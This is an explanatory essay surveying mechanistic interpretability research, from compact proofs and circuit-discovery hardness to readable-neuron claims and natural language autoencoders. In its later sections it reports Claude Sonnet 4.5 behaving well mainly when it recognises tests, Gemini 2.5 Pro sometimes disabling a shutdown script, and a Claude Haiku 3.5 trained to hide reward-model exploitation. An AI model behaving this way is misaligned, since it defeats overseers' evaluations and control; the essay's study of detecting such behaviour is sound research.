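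A common reply is that networks are much easier to study than brains. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate everything in a language model, including its training. But Jonas and Kording had the same access to the chip. Access helps when researchers use it to isolate one computation, as Feucht and colleagues did with their questions about months. It also helps to have a guess about what to look for, which the people who explained modular addition could make because they already knew trigonometry.

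### Explaining the training instead of the weights

Two years later, Kording and the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap made a more general argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn what the code does. After training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody they know can explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to those weights.

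They think this is because meaningful understanding has so far required a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in order will never lose. Go has no such list, although people have written instruction books for it for centuries. However many rules a book contains, the ones it leaves out still matter a great deal.

Everyday knowledge, like Go, is hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that there is a famous song about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a system that knows them all has to store each one. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, do not readily compress to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and nobody can understand the compressed versions either.

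They conclude that a network can be described compactly by its architecture, its objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and its learning rule, which fit into a few equations. Everything else about the network comes from the data, which are too complicated to describe in words. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

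Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom, but a similar middle level of description may not exist for neural networks. Lillicrap and Kording argue, in the case of brains, that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry a memory going back to birth. A network's weights likewise differ from one another and depend on all its training data.

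The recipe explains why networks of a certain kind come to work, but not what a particular network does. The learning rule does very little to explain why CLIP mistakes a labelled apple for whatever the label names. Lillicrap and Kording mainly claim that the recipe is more useful to people who want to build or change such systems. They also offer a good test for any account of the weights, which is whether a programmer could use it to write the network without training. The curve circuit whose weights one of Olah's colleagues set by hand passes this test, but it is a small part of one classifier. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a full account of an ImageNet network may come one day, and agree that it would be far easier to reach than an account of the brain, because researchers can run any experiment they like on the network.

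*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in The Transmitter on AI in brain research, also distinguishes theories from mere predictions by their compression. Astronomers predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years by adding circles to circles. Newton's law hardly improved the predictions, but it covered every orbit as well as falling apples and the tides, and a person could reason with it.

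The essay describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The network predicted positions very accurately. When they trained it further to give the forces between the bodies, the forces made no sense and implied different laws of gravitation for different subsets of the data. This result challenges Ayonrinde and Jaburi's expectation that a network that generalises will contain a regularity people can state briefly. Vafa's network may have contained only a collection of rules of thumb. The evidence is indirect, though, since a network could use a law to predict positions and still give the wrong forces after more training. Other networks do seem to compress what they learn. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a network's internal complexity typically falls when it groks. Whether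 a short account exists probably depends on the task and the network.

### What a short account leaves out

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that even if somebody produced a short account of a large model, it would leave out the cases that matter most for safety.

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, less than a billionth of that size. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built something much smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers. A summary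 leaves out these situations first, and they are often where the risks are.

Modular addition supports part of this view, since the network that learned it follows a short formula and the task doesn't require a transformer. But an explanation doesn't have to fit in a paragraph. Engineers understand the 6502 chip without keeping all 3,510 transistors in mind, because they can look at one module at a time and trust their description of the others. An explanation of a network could be long and still be understood in the same way.

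Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with a list of disappointments:

- In 2021 researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT and found a clear pattern. On a different set of sentences the pattern disappeared.
- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handle one task. These parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
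- Saliency maps highlight the areas of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. A 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when the researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.
- Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving them lower priority.

The BERT and Chinchilla examples fit the argument well, because in both cases a neat account held for the inputs researchers had studied but failed on others. The rest of the list is less relevant. Saliency maps do not describe a network's parts, and a method can be worse than others at detecting harmful messages without being wrong about what is inside the network. Hendrycks and Hiscott also ignore the work on modular addition when they call the returns "roughly nonexistent", although that work did not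 directly improve safety.

They would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect or adjust traits such as honesty. But a single direction for honesty is a much shorter summary than a circuit, so it should leave out even more of the edge cases.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

If understanding is a kind of compression, we should be able to measure how much of it somebody has. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured it by the length of a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

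The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one lower, and copies what it attends to. Given 9, 7, 5 and 2, it would put about 92% of its attention on the 9.

Gross and colleagues then set out to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. The obvious way is to run the network on all $64^4$, or 16,777,216, possible inputs and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and amounts to complete transparency on a small scale, but it neither requires nor provides any understanding of how the network works.

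A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. Because of how attention blends its inputs, a network that is right about certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right about the more varied sequences they come from, so the proof only has to check the simpler ones. A still shorter proof uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It groups together the numbers well below the largest and assumes that the input always contains the most harmful of them. In general, the proof must assume the worst about any part whose function is unknown.

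| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check only the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also group the smaller numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts the quantities that someone who accepts the proof's account of the network would still have to find by observation. The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and leaves far fewer such quantities. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker because its account of the network is only approximately true. Proofs that treat attention as depending only on size tended to give stronger guarantees for networks in which this was closer to the truth.

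The most interesting result is a failed attempt to shorten the proof. Several matrices together determine the attention, and Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each one separately. The errors this introduced were small, but the proof had to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Anyone can confirm that the errors stay small by multiplying out the matrices, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why they do. If they are right, there are facts about a network that people can check but cannot explain, as this view predicts.

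These were toy networks, and Gross and colleagues say that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. A proof of accuracy also covers only one property. Someone could have a short proof that a network is right 95% of the time without knowing what it does the rest of the time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nonetheless recommends the method for checking causal explanations from any source, because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. It also cites later work that uses the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

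*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses proofs to certify circuits. The researchers join a circuit and the full network into one larger network that feeds both the same input, then use a verification program to prove that the two outputs stay close across a continuous range of inputs. On small image classifiers, tiny changes to the input broke circuits that the usual sampling methods had found. A certificate rules out such failures within the range, but it does not explain what the circuit is doing.

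### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers have to find a circuit before they can certify it. A network of only 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined whether an algorithm could avoid searching through them. One problem they studied is finding a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that by itself produces the network's output for one input.

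They proved that this problem is NP-hard. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, illustrates this kind of difficulty with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would solve them all. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as these.

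Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-hard, and so is finding a small set to patch. These problems are no easier in shallow networks, and accepting a nearly minimal circuit does not generally make them easier. Finding a small circuit that works on every input, rather than just one, is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass their tests on one dataset often fail elsewhere.

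An easier task is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which contains at least one necessary neuron but may include many useless ones. A popular kind of automatic search removes parts one at a time while the behaviour survives, and Adolfi and colleagues think that it mostly finds circuits like this. Even a circuit in which every part seems essential may be larger than it needs to be. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that outputs 1 whenever an odd number of its six parts output 1. Its first part copies the input $x_2$, and its second and third both copy $x_1$. The other three cancel out. The first three parts together give the right output, $x_2$, because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one of these three gives wrong answers, so all three look necessary, even though the first part would be enough on its own.

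In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, removing the basis for many hardness results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero.

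The circuit results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm as long as P does not equal NP, a weaker assumption that is still open. The results about shallow networks need another assumption, that some problems in a class called W[1] stay hard even when a chosen feature, such as the depth of the network, is small. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this assumption, so its refutation removes one reason to believe it without showing that it is false. The refutation has made no practical difference yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

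These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. A good guess can also avoid the search, because checking whether a proposed circuit gives the right output on one input takes a single run. The results make it unlikely that one efficient procedure could extract the smallest circuit from every network. They do not rule out explaining particular networks, and an explanation does not have to use the smallest circuit.

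### Whether any science meets the standard

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a position paper, objects that no science has a mechanistic understanding of a living system comparable in complexity to a neural network. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how they work. Employers put people in high-stakes jobs based on their behaviour, without asking for brain scans. The paper argues that mechanists and their critics both apply a double standard by treating mechanistic understanding as the goal.

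It proposes to score methods by how well they predict a model's behaviour in increasingly unfamiliar conditions. In a pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model, a probe on the activations scored 0.501 on unfamiliar material, no better than chance, while predictions from the model's outward behaviour scored 0.104 (lower is better). But a probe detects only correlations, so the pilot shows little about how well a tested causal account would do.

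The charge is fair against anyone who dismisses interpretability because it cannot sum up a model in a paragraph, since nobody can sum up a person in a paragraph either. It does not refute the claim that transparency and understanding are separate. Doctors who use lithium safely without knowing how it works show that understanding is sometimes unnecessary, but they still lack that understanding. They can also rely more on experience with earlier patients, because patients' bodies work in much the same way. When two networks give the same answers by different algorithms, as the Clock and Pizza networks do, good experience with one is a weaker reason to trust the other.

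## The view that most neurons can already be read

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay arguing that most of a network's own neurons are easy to read. Mechanists and their critics have mostly agreed that they are hard to read, and Cammarata argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misjudged the evidence. If most neurons are easy to read, researchers can study a network directly instead of first training a second model to take it apart. They would still have to show that someone who can read the neurons understands the network as a whole.

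### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws this distinction because people often assume the two are the same.

According to the hypothesis, a network that has more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Suppose a network with four neurons has to store six concepts. Four neurons make six different pairs, so each concept can have its own pair. Cats might get neurons 1 and 2, cars 1 and 3, rain 1 and 4, and so on, with bread getting 3 and 4. Neuron 1 then responds to cats, cars and rain. A later layer can still detect a cat by checking that neurons 1 and 2 are both active. The scheme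 fails when a picture contains both a cat and bread, because all four neurons are then active and all six concepts seem to be present. But most concepts are absent from most pictures, so this might not happen often.

If networks work like this, labelling their neurons is nearly pointless. Six concepts can be assigned to six pairs in 720 equally good ways, so neuron 1 responds to cats, cars and rain only by accident. Before they could study anything, researchers would have to separate the concepts, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do. Anthropic (2023) adopted this approach after concluding that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

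### A V shape and "do it yourself"

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the examples that persuaded them. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. On this account, the neuron detects one feature and was mislabelled. Unlike a detector for cats and cars, a V detector should also respond to V shapes on other things.

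Another example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in an unusual combination of neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers uses that combination, as if no later neuron in the four-neuron network responded to 1 and 2 being active together. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

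The last layer of InceptionV1 originally had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general where a large one had several for different kinds of car. This differs from the prediction of superposition, which is that smaller networks mix more unrelated concepts because they have less room.

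This is the best evidence in the essay, because superposition failed a test it could have passed. But the evidence comes from one family of image classifiers and depends on a subjective judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses that grow out of its old ones. During training, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron develop would show how these uses are connected, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably call it polysemantic.

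The danger is that people can find a connection between almost any two things, and each connection they accept reduces the number of neurons counted as polysemantic. Records of training help guard against this. For example, if "diy" had appeared long after "do it yourself", the proposed history would be wrong. A connection that someone suggests after looking only at the fully trained neuron deserves less trust.

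### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They count the "poles" of neurons, meaning their positive and negative activations, separately. A ReLU neuron has no negative activations, but many recent language models use a different kind of neuron, which computes two weighted sums, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after passing the first through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU:

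$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u$$

If $g$ is 2 and $u$ is 3, the activation is about 1.76 × 3 = 5.3. If $u$ is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, $w$, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so its positive and negative poles push the stream in opposite directions.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The 90% figure is higher than it would be if neurons were counted instead, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two poles with one job each.

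The figures also depend on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of the neurons in small samples he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures. He presents such percentages as a rough guide, and the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

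He contrasts them with two results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Between that 1.7% and the recent 90%, the models, the tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable all changed. To find out how much each change contributed to the increase, somebody would have to apply the old and new standards to the same neurons.

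In November Cammarata and four colleagues followed the essay with a technical paper. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model. Its MLPs are divided into many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. This gives researchers a reason to concentrate on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

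Most of the neurons had either a single "mode" (a group of related uses) or one mode that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's uses by which other parts of the network drive it and which parts use its output, rather than just comparing the texts that activate it. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since the description "places in America" would pick out most passages about Colorado from random text. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token from its description. For strong activations, these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating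 the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The descriptions therefore predict something about how a neuron will respond to new inputs, but not what the model will answer.

### What a neuron adds

Work at Anthropic supports part of Cammarata's case with a different method. Most earlier labels are correlational because they describe the inputs that activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

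One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, although the neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. The automatic description of this neuron, from a 2024 project at the research group Transluce, doesn't mention John.

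Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds using the J-lens, a method that converts activations in the middle of a model into the words they make more likely. It measures how small changes at one layer affect later layers and averages the results over many positions in many texts. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This result calls for some caution because Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy measurements at some positions can corrupt the average. The result is also narrower than Cammarata's, because it doesn't count neurons that add one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

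Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone could therefore read each of these neurons, but no single one would account for the answer.

If neurons are already good units, models trained to replace them should learn some of the same units. One such model is the transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features correspond to single neurons. The other features vary with the random seed used in training, which makes them look less like parts of the network. But many of them represent concepts that people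 can interpret and that no single neuron represents, so a catalogue of neurons would miss them.

Superposition may also be real but confined to the residual stream. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A method that splits MLPs into working pieces has also found fewer pieces than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read the neurons and still struggle to read the stream through which the neurons affect one another.

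### From labels to behaviour

Several researchers doubt that readable neurons make much difference. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects their reactions from the same MIT Technology Review report. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. He also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

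Calling parts of the essay a "hunch" was fair in October, but it is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published interventions and predictive tests. Hilton's point is harder to answer, and it is compatible with the 90% figure because a good label can still leave out nearly everything about a neuron. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights. Two thirds of them determine when the neuron activates and how strongly, and the other third determines what it adds. The label "John" describes only the effect of that last third.

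Suppose a chatbot has a neuron $p$ that responds to passwords, a neuron $q$ that responds when the user owns the account, and a neuron $r$ that makes the chatbot refuse. In network A, $r = \text{ReLU}(p - q)$, and in network B, $r = \text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$. The same three labels are correct for both networks.

| Request | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ in network A | $r$ in network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
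| Asks for a password, owns the account | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Owns the account, asks for something else | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions passwords at length, owns the account | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Network A refuses strangers and helps owners, while network B does the opposite, and nobody could tell this from the labels. Suppose a researcher tests network A on only the first three requests and concludes that it always helps owners. This is wrong, because network A refuses the last request, where a long discussion of passwords outweighs the evidence of ownership. Someone who knew how $p$ and $q$ combine would have predicted the refusal. Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks are a real case of the same problem, since both arrange numbers in circles but combine them differently.

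Cammarata agrees that the essay is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Transluce researchers had already begun to study such combinations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits made of ordinary neurons and found them as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched its verbs to their subjects. They also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A model could go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised Austin as the answer and activate a "Texas" neuron as a by-product. The neurons would have the same labels in either case. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for separate steps, including the one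 from city to state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them.

Doing this for everything a large model does will be difficult. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a team posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's test of sparsity on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons in total. A person reading one label per second would need more than three days to read the labels for a single token in the largest model.

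The team also questions how far Goodfire's 7.8% applies. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so some of that selectivity comes from the sorting. The team has not yet tried this test on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

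Neurons are also only part of a transformer. Researchers first found the circuit for repeated sequences in a small model that has no MLPs, and therefore no neurons to label. In larger models, attention still helps determine what reaches the neurons.

The hardest cases are inputs unlike any that researchers have examined. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people took up this research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appears in use. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado but also, in rare cases, to tornadoes. An audit without tornadoes in its data would give the neuron a label that passed every check but omitted this second response. The omission is harmless here, but developers also worry about behaviour that appears only after an unusual trigger.

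Readable neurons can help here if researchers have something to compare them with. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models given extra training with those of the original models. They used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights without guessing the trigger. The method needs an earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour, which is not available if the model learned the behaviour during its original training.

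## The view that understanding should be judged by its use

Shone and Dunlap helped an auditor find a model's hidden behaviours without a full account of the model. Pragmatists think interpretability research should aim for results like this. They judge whether researchers have understood something by what those researchers can now do that they couldn't before.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. This was a notable change of mind for Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition. Barez and colleagues now count pragmatic interpretability among six research orientations in the field.

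### A measurable task and the simplest method

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the procedure. Researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. They can't study the future models they worry about, so they choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on a current model and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the easiest methods first, whether or not these involve looking inside the network. They might change the prompt, read the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, train a probe, or steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. They develop more complicated methods only if these fail.

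The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic found a direction associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The group derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not need to know how the model recognises a test.

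Google DeepMind's team says the direction might also carry something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the 8% instead of uncovering it. The team doubts this, but ruling it out requires some knowledge of what the direction does, so even this practical result depends on a modest causal explanation.

In another case the team studied a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a setting where it could disable a script that would shut it down, and sometimes it did. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. On Woodward's account this result already explains something, because it identifies what the behaviour depends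 on.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

The team reached this position partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The error fell but stayed above zero, and nobody could say what the improvement allowed anyone to do.

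Comparisons on practical tasks were more informative. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a chosen concept into their answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average. LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, scored about 0.6, and sparse autoencoders scored less than 0.2.

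Sparse autoencoders also did worse than a simpler method at detecting concepts. That method averages the activations on texts that contain a concept, averages those on texts that don't, and uses the difference as a probe. Given one text of each kind, it ranked the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 70% for the autoencoders.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, looked for conditions that might suit sparse autoencoders better. They trained probes on 113 datasets, in settings where examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or where the test data differed from the training data. Probes built on autoencoder features sometimes performed best on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve the results. Google DeepMind's team had expected a probe made of a few readable features to work better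 on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

The evidence on steering looks less one-sided in 2026. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark by using a supervised procedure to choose and label the features. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from picking the wrong features or labelling them badly. But prompting had scored well above LoRA, so coming close to LoRA doesn't make autoencoders the best way to steer. The supervised procedure also loses some of the main advantage of autoencoders, which is that nobody has to specify beforehand what to look for.

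That attraction is why the team still recommends sparse autoencoders for exploration. Researchers using them came across features they had not been looking for, which are active when a model can recall facts about a person or place. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better to build a dataset for it.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders also suit exploration, and their results are much easier to read because they are in ordinary English instead of a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation.

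Suppose the model is reading a poem and a researcher wants to know what its activation contains at the end of a line. The method works as follows:

1. The researcher records the activation at that token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. One position in the prompt is a placeholder, and the recorded activation goes there in place of the numbers that would normally stand for a word.
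3. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, such as a remark that the text is a comic rhyme likely to end in "rabbit".
4. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads this description without seeing the poem or the original activation. A simple learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.

The closer the guess is to the original, the better the description scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the score as the fraction of variance explained:

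$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error from always guessing the mean activation}}$$

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The systems for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies learn together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to produce the kind the reconstructor can use.

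A description can score well without being true, or even being in English. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked another Claude model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and began by training both copies on the resulting summaries. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to this style. The descriptions sound like reports of thought partly because the verbalizer was first trained on these guesses.

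### What the text was good for

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the user had mentioned anything Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

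Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes using the method to look for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. The paper reports such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

The most measurable success came in an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The training produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor won if it found their shared cause. With the descriptions and no access to the training data, it won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the descriptions, even when it had other interpretability tools, including a sparse autoencoder.

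That is a large relative improvement, although the auditor still failed in most attempts. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained invented documents about the flaws, this simpler method worked well on its own and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions are most valuable when nobody has the relevant data or knows what to search for.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt about the case studies. In each of the four they examined, including the one about languages, Claude Opus could guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. A pragmatist should take this seriously, because asking a model to guess takes much less compute than training two copies of it.

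### What a good reconstruction leaves unchecked

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model is reading. One wrongly described a passage about Korean history as mentioning a particular historical work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes, especially those that recur over several tokens, more than specific claims, and checking important findings by other means.

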